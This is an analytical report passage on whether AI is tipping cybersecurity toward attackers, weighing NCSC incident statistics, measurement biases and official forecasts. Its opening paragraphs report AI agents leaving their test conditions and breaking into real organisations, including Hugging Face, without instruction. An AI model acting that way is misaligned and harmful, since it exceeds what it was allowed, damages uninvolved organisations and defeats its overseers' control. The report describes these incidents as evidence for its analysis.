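In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The intrusion was therefore not misuse, but it shows that AI agents can break into a real technology company. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. Most criminals couldn't afford to run that many agents on a leading model.

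UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have also left their test conditions and hacked real organisations. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. A stunt is unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

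### Old weaknesses and new ones

None of the campaigns described here includes a confirmed case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day. Claude wrote exploit code for GTG-1002, but that is different from finding a zero-day.

Defenders have shown that AI can find software flaws, including the PHP flaws. Attackers tried to exploit those flaws before the public announcement, but nobody has established how the attackers learned of them.

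Even if criminals regularly used AI models to find the flaws they exploit, this would be hard to confirm. A victim sees the attack, and perhaps the exploit, but cannot tell from either whether a person or a model found the flaw. To find out, investigators would need the attacker's files, as Amazon had in the FortiGate case, or the model developer's logs, as Anthropic had. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no logs with any developer. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

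Attackers also have a good reason to avoid using zero-days unnecessarily, because each use risks revealing the flaw to defenders, who will then fix it. While thousands of organisations still have leaked or default passwords, a criminal who wants money can save a zero-day for a target without them.

### Did AI replace skill or multiply it?

GTG-1002 already had a state's resources, and Claude let its staff do more. The FortiGate attacker had much less skill, and AI made up for some of that, but not enough to get through good defences. The FBI makes a stronger claim about ARTEX, which it says lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated campaigns.

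Scale can partly make up for a lack of skill, especially for thieves who don't care whom they steal from. Suppose 2% of companies have a weakness that a novice's tool can exploit. Someone with time to try only 10 companies has about an 18% chance of finding at least one weak one. An automated tool that tries 1,000 will find about 20, even if it is no better at breaking into any particular company.

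A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry gains much less from trying many targets. This agrees with Slayton's argument that the balance between attack and defence depends on what the attacker wants. An agent that searches exhaustively could still help the spy, since a large ministry may have one forgotten website among hundreds. The FBI notes that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old employee applications.

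### Who notices, and what goes unreported

The developer, an outside company and the victims' own side each caught different attacks.

| Case | Main weaknesses exploited | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Flaws that Claude looked for in the targets' systems | Anthropic, from activity on its service |
| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | Weak passwords and exposed management pages | Amazon, from files on the attacker's server |
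| Attacks in the NCSC's notice, autumn 2026 | Leaked or default passwords, bad configuration | Organisations that reported incidents |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Not disclosed | The EU's own institutions |

A model's developer can catch an attack that the victims have missed, and can warn several victims at once. As more attackers use cheap open-weight models, which no developer can monitor, a growing share of attacks will probably be discovered only if the victim or a security company notices them.

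Published cases probably make attackers who use AI look clumsier than they are, because careful attackers are more likely to hide their use of AI. Amazon understood the FortiGate campaign so well because the attacker had left attack plans, source code and victims' details on a publicly accessible server. If the attacker had hidden these, Amazon might have seen 600 break-ins through weak passwords with no sign of AI.

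The same problem affects the observation that AI attacks are noisy. Suppose 100 attackers use AI and 20 of them are quiet. If defenders notice half of the noisy attackers but only 5% of the quiet ones, they will find 40 noisy attackers and one quiet one. About 98% of the known attackers will be noisy, compared with 80% of all the attackers.

Victims often keep quiet too. The Commission discovered the attack in October but confirmed it publicly only on November 19, after Politico had reported it. A private company that doesn't take questions from journalists every day might never have disclosed it.

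Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 its own full report because it was the first case of its kind. Malpedia, an online library about malicious software, links 37 of Anthropic's tracking labels to a single misuse report the company published in September 2026. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a change in what Anthropic decides to report.

Some of these biases exaggerate AI's role rather than hide it. Journalists are drawn to attacks that involve AI, while similar attacks without it may go unreported. Security companies have an incentive to emphasise AI because they sell products to counter the new threat. For victims, an AI attack is a less embarrassing explanation than an unchanged default password.

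## Incident statistics and forecasts

Annual totals include many attacks that would never be written up individually, so they are better than case reports for detecting a general shift in advantage towards attackers. But they also have faults, and the main British series ends just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026.

### What the figures would look like if attack were outpacing defence

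If attack were outpacing defence, there should be more successful attacks, or each should do more damage. Attackers should also be getting faster at exploiting new flaws and spreading through networks, without defenders speeding up their response to match. A rise in attempted attacks isn't enough to show that attackers are pulling ahead. If criminals double their attempts from 1,000 one year to 2,000 the next, while defenders cut the share that succeed from 10% to 5%, 100 attacks succeed in both years and defence has kept pace.

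The NCSC set itself a similar test in January 2024. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". The test is useful because the agency wrote it before knowing the results. But attacks could increase for reasons unrelated to AI, and attackers could use AI very well without causing any increase if defenders improved as much.

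### The British totals

The NCSC counts the reports of cyberattacks it receives, the incidents that need its support, and how many of those incidents it considers nationally significant. Its annual counts run from September to August. The figures below come from NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

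| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The NCSC received 6% fewer reports in 2026 than in 2024, and 22% fewer incidents needed its support. These declines are modest evidence against a large increase in successful attacks on British organisations before September 2026.

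The third count is much harder to interpret, because it more than doubled and then fell by 61%. Chance is a poor explanation for changes this large, since if incidents were independent and the underlying rate were steady at about 140 a year, the count would usually stay between about 116 and 164.

A change in definition could explain why the number of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in 2024 to 204 in 2025, then fell to 80 in 2026. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) describes these incidents as having a substantial impact on national security, the economy or critical infrastructure. The NCSC compared the 2024 and 2025 counts directly, so it evidently regarded them as comparable. ITPro and techUK use the same label for the 2026 incidents, but neither explains the fall.

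The share of supported incidents that received the label went from 21% to 48% and back to 24%. This pattern could result from staff applying the label more generously for a year, a year of unusually serious attacks, or one flaw that exposed dozens of important organisations at once. Incidents in a higher category, "highly significant", rose from 12 to 18 in 2025. This was a much smaller proportional increase than in the broader category, but with such low numbers the difference is weak evidence about the cause.

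Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. About 75% had suspected links to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). Only nine months of this period fall within the NCSC's 2026 counting year, but the gap between these 200-plus incidents and the 80 classed as nationally significant suggests that most incidents involving infrastructure don't meet that threshold.

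The NCSC concluded in November 2026 that the threat had grown faster than Britain's defences, according to techUK. Its incident counts don't show this, but the agency could still be right, because it sees classified intelligence and a spy who has broken into a power company may do no visible damage for years. In ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, Horne describes adversaries "establishing footholds" that they could later use to cause mass disruption during a conflict. However, part of the NCSC's job is to persuade organisations to spend more on security, so its conclusion would be more convincing if it published supporting figures.

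### How much the 2026 count can rule out

Much of the 2026 counting year had passed before the models that most worried the NCSC appeared. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April, seven months into that counting year, and attackers had begun using ARTEX by August.

The annual total rose by 6%, so reports probably did not double in the spring. If they had stayed at the previous year's monthly rate until the end of March and then doubled for the other five months, the total would have risen by about 42%. Doubling only in August would have raised it by just 8%, so the annual total provides some evidence about the spring but very little about the end of the summer.

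The rise that the NCSC has seen since September falls in the next counting year. If the agency keeps to its usual timetable, it won't publish that year's total until autumn 2027. By then, both the attackers' models and the defenders' tools will have changed again.

### Why totals can mislead in both directions

Reports can stay nearly level while attacks increase. Suppose attackers break into 5,000 organisations one year and 35% of the victims tell the NCSC, giving 1,750 reports. The next year, attackers break into 6,000, but only 30% of victims report it, giving 1,800. Attacks have risen by 20% but reports by only 3%. Reports could also rise without an increase in attacks if the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring new sectors under regulation, led more victims to come forward.

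Better detection can also raise or lower the incident count. The NCSC sent 542 individual warnings to organisations affected by cyber incidents in its 2024 reporting year, up from 258 the year before. Almost half concerned intruders who had not yet released ransomware. Such a warning reveals an intrusion that might have gone unnoticed, which adds to the number of known incidents, but it may also prevent a much more serious incident.

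Enrolment in the NCSC's automated Early Warning service rose by 52% in the 2026 reporting year, techUK reports, and the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. More organisations will receive alerts as more enrol, even if attackers do nothing different. To find out whether attacks had increased, the NCSC would have to compare the same group of organisations from one year to the next.

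Espionage often enters the public record late. In March 2024 the British government blamed Chinese state-affiliated attackers for a breach of the Electoral Commission's systems between 2021 and 2022. If AI is helping spies hide better, one of the first effects could be a fall in the number of detected intrusions.

Incident totals also give a small incident as much weight as a large one. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for hospitals, disrupted thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts. Attacks that nearly succeed may barely affect the totals. An attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if it had worked, according to the Ukrainian outlet Новини.LIVE's *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами* (2026).

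Many things besides AI affect how often criminals and states attack. In 2024 the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took control of the computers behind LockBit, then the leading ransomware group, and Britain sanctioned 16 members of another Russian gang. Russia's war in Ukraine has encouraged attacks on countries that support Ukraine. A fall in ransomware after a police operation, or a rise during a war, would therefore be weak evidence of whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

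### Are attackers getting faster?

Time to exploit is the most direct measure of the race between exploits and patches. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) said that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. Attackers made thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws of October 2026 before the public announcement. Famous flaws attract unusual attention, though, so that case is a poor guide to what normally happens.

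The measured average time to exploit can fall even if attackers are no faster. Suppose attackers exploit half of the flaws they use 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 400 days, so the true average is 205 days. An analyst who looks at this year's flaws three months after their disclosure will see only the quick exploits and calculate an average of 10 days. Attackers will therefore seem to exploit recent flaws faster than older ones, unless the analyst allows for the shorter observation period.

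The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited. A better measure would be the share of all newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within a fixed period, such as a week. It would treat old and new flaws equally and show whether attackers were exploiting more flaws and whether they were doing so sooner.

Another measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes after entering a network to move to a second computer on it. CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intrusions, put the average at 29 minutes in 2025. At that speed, an intruder could reach a second computer before staff who check alerts once an hour noticed the break-in. But the average can include only intrusions that CrowdStrike could see and in which the intruder reached a second computer.

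Better defence can also shorten the average breakout time. Suppose five intruders would need 10, 30, 50, 90 and 120 minutes to reach a second computer, an average of 60 minutes. If defenders remove every intruder within an hour, the two slowest never reach one, and the average for the other three is 30 minutes. Attackers then appear twice as fast, even though defenders stopped 40% of them. A falling breakout time is therefore bad news only if the share of intruders who reach a second computer is steady or rising.

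Time to detection, or how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices, has a similar problem. Ransomware criminals reveal themselves when they demand money, often soon after they get in, while spies may stay hidden for months. If ransomware becomes more common relative to espionage, the average time to detection falls even if defenders get no better at finding intruders.

ITPro reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's 2026 review started in one of four ways: attackers exploited an application open to the internet, sent phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running harmful software), misused a valid account, or exploited a remote access service. These routes are all familiar, which fits the NCSC's finding that no use of AI it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

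Changes in the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw are harder to interpret, because the share can rise even when attackers exploit no more flaws than before. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches start with a flaw and 80 with a stolen password. If better login checks halve the password breaches, flaws will account for 20 of 60 breaches, and their share will rise from 20% to 33%.

### Ransomware and insurance

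Ransomware figures come closer to measuring harm, because a victim usually knows that an attack has happened. The NCSC received 317 reports of ransomware activity in its 2024 reporting year, up from 297. It managed 20 of the resulting incidents, 13 of which it classed as nationally significant. The rise of about 7% in reports came before models could do most of an attack, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence about AI.

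Total ransom payments depend on whether victims choose to pay as well as on how many attacks succeed. The NCSC and insurance bodies have published guidance to discourage payment, and 40 members of an international group against ransomware have endorsed it. If victims follow this guidance, payments could fall even as attacks disrupt more hospitals. The NCSC also notes that some gangs now skip encryption and threaten to publish stolen data instead. Good backups let a victim recover encrypted files without paying, but they don't stop a thief from publishing private records.

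The first estimate of a year's ransom payments is often too low, because analysts trace cryptocurrency to accounts they have linked to criminals and keep discovering more of these accounts. A reported fall in the latest year may therefore shrink when the estimate is revised.

Insurance claims are useful because they give the damage in money, but they cover only insured organisations and the losses their policies include. If insurers refuse to cover firms with poor security, claims may fall because the most vulnerable firms are no longer in the data. Insurers also have a commercial interest in how people see the risk, since it affects what they can charge.

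Insurance claims data offer some evidence that ordinary precautions work. According to a minister's foreword to the NCSC's 2024 review, businesses that implement Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance.

Certification is probably not the only cause of the difference, since firms that seek it may already be more careful than others. HSToday notes that certification comes with automatic insurance for British organisations with annual turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation. If the comparison includes them, the certified group contains many small firms that never chose to buy cyber insurance, perhaps because they had little to lose. The figure also predates attacks by AI agents, so it doesn't show how well the same precautions work against them. However, basic precautions address most of the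 weaknesses that ARTEX users have exploited.

### Who decides that an attack was "AI-enabled"?

Any count of AI-enabled attacks depends on how much AI an attack has to involve. A criminal might use a model to correct the spelling in a phishing email, to write malicious software in advance, or to run the whole attack. The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that every type of attacker was already using AI to some extent, so if any use counts, a large share of attacks may have been AI-enabled for years. There may be only a few confirmed cases in which a model ran the whole attack.

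Some uses of AI in cyberattacks are also much easier to prove than others. Ukrainian authorities found that LameHug, malware linked to the Russian group APT28, used a language model to generate its commands. Investigators can find evidence of this in the malware itself. If a person had asked a model to write ordinary malware and then checked the result, investigators might find no evidence that a model was involved.

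The same campaign can therefore add very different amounts to a total. According to CrowdStrike, cited by ITPro, the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. This would add one to a count of AI-enabled campaigns but more than 200 to a count of targets. Other counts of the group's victims are lower, perhaps because not every attack succeeded.

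An increase in the number of attacks that security companies label as AI-enabled is weak evidence that attackers are gaining on defenders. Existing attackers could have changed their tools, or investigators could have learned to recognise AI use. The NCSC's report of a marked rise since September is somewhat better evidence because it draws on incidents that victims reported, but the agency gave no figure to compare with earlier months.

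### How earlier forecasts turned out

The NCSC has published forecasts since January 2024 and expresses them on the British intelligence community's probability scale. On this scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. This makes the forecasts easier to check than most warnings about cyberattacks, although some would be hard to prove wrong.

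The January 2024 assessment said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Attack totals alone can't be used to test this forecast, because we don't know what would have happened if attackers had no AI. Even if attacks had halved, they might have fallen further without AI.

Its more specific predictions had mixed success. It called advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025, and no major case now known happened before then. It also predicted that AI would help most with deceiving people, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues later found about how attackers were using AI.

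The analysts were less accurate about who would benefit. They thought sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025, had state backing, but it used a commercial model and didn't need its own training data. The assessment also predicted that AI would not help unskilled attackers move through a network once they were inside. But by early 2026, just as the two-year forecast ended, the FortiGate attacker, who had limited skill, was using AI to plan attacks inside victims' networks.

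The analysts had assumed no major breakthrough in AI during those two years and warned that one could change their conclusions. The warning was sensible, but it wouldn't have helped a hospital decide in 2024 how much to spend on security.

#### The forecast to 2027

The May 2025 assessment was better in several respects. It predicted that the most important development would come from finding and exploiting software flaws, a year before Mythos Preview found hundreds in Firefox. It also predicted that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and that criminals would turn AI penetration-testing tools into services for less skilled attackers. ARTEX, which now has a commercial version, closely fits this prediction.

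The assessment gave a "remote chance", about 5% or less, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore predicted a divide between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that didn't. This looks right so far, since developers have reserved their models' strongest cyber abilities for vetted users and many organisations still can't install ordinary patches promptly.

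Its riskiest prediction was that advanced attacks were unlikely to be automated from start to finish by 2027 and would still need skilled people. No confirmed attack by a criminal or a state has clearly disproved this. The known ARTEX attacks have mostly exploited simple weaknesses, few attackers could afford to run as many agents as broke into Hugging Face, and Zero Energy was a simulation.

Even a clear counterexample wouldn't prove the NCSC's probability wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests that the technical obstacles fell sooner than the NCSC expected. An organisation that saw "unlikely" in May 2025 and decided not to prepare would have made a serious mistake.

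#### A window of three to five months

In May 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks gave a much shorter deadline, estimating that defenders had three to five months to get ahead of attackers, a period that ended between August and October. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, which fits the forecast.

This is only modest evidence of skill at forecasting. There is no agreed way to tell when such a window has closed. The attackers in the NCSC's cases mostly relied on weaknesses such as leaked passwords, which they could have exploited without the newest models. Palo Alto Networks also sells products a worried company might buy before the deadline. Still, anyone who used those months to remove old accounts and close exposed services would have been better prepared for the attacks that came.

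### What official bodies expect now

The NCSC's current forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), appeared alongside its annual review in November and runs to 2028. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), attackers are unlikely to change their goals fundamentally by 2028, but AI is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency also considers it highly likely that AI will have become a more regular part of Russian and Chinese hacking by then.

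Its most widely reported judgement is that criminals are highly likely to use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* presents this as a threat to essential services, but a single such attack would make the forecast correct, even if it did little damage. Suppose that criminals launch 20 ransomware attacks on infrastructure by then and each independently has a 10% chance of using such software. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, which is within the range for "highly likely".

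Probability words can also change when people repeat a forecast. In a June 2026 speech, Horne said it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. In RUSI's summary of the speech, they "will likely" do so. On the official scale, that lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%.

Horne gave his strongest warning at the launch of the annual review, when he said Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* adds that he expected this "in the coming months". He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit much more widely. "A real prospect" isn't on the scale and could mean 20% or 80%,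 but the warning has a short deadline, and the 2027 total should show whether he was right.

The NCSC also describes a pessimistic scenario for 2028 in which powerful AI tools reach inexperienced attackers as well as state groups, and attacks around the world become much more numerous and complex. This is something that could happen, not a prediction, and it has no probability attached. If the FBI is right about what ARTEX does for unskilled attackers, the spread of powerful tools to inexperienced attackers has already partly happened. Новини.LIVE reports that the people who direct operations remain important to them for now.

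In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk" and that "we must act swiftly to remain ahead". The word "remain" is only weak evidence that defenders were still ahead in June, because the statement was meant to get managers to act. The NCSC, by contrast, concluded in November that the threat had grown faster than Britain's defences.

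Independent experts are more cautious about the overall balance between attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. The National Academies' experts expect attackers to gain in the near term but think AI may eventually favour defenders.

These bodies agree that AI will make familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and the NCSC has repeatedly warned that poorly protected organisations will fall further behind. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because the NCSC is one of the Five Eyes agencies and forecasters in different countries rely on many of the same model tests and case reports. The NCSC also uses classified intelligence, which may make its forecasts more accurate but prevents outsiders from checking its reasoning.

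The forecasts are most reliable about the direction of change in the next year or two, because AI agents are already attacking real organisations and cheap models are improving. They are much less reliable about how much damage will follow, which depends partly on how defenders respond to them. If enough organisations fix old weaknesses because of a forecast, it could later look exaggerated.
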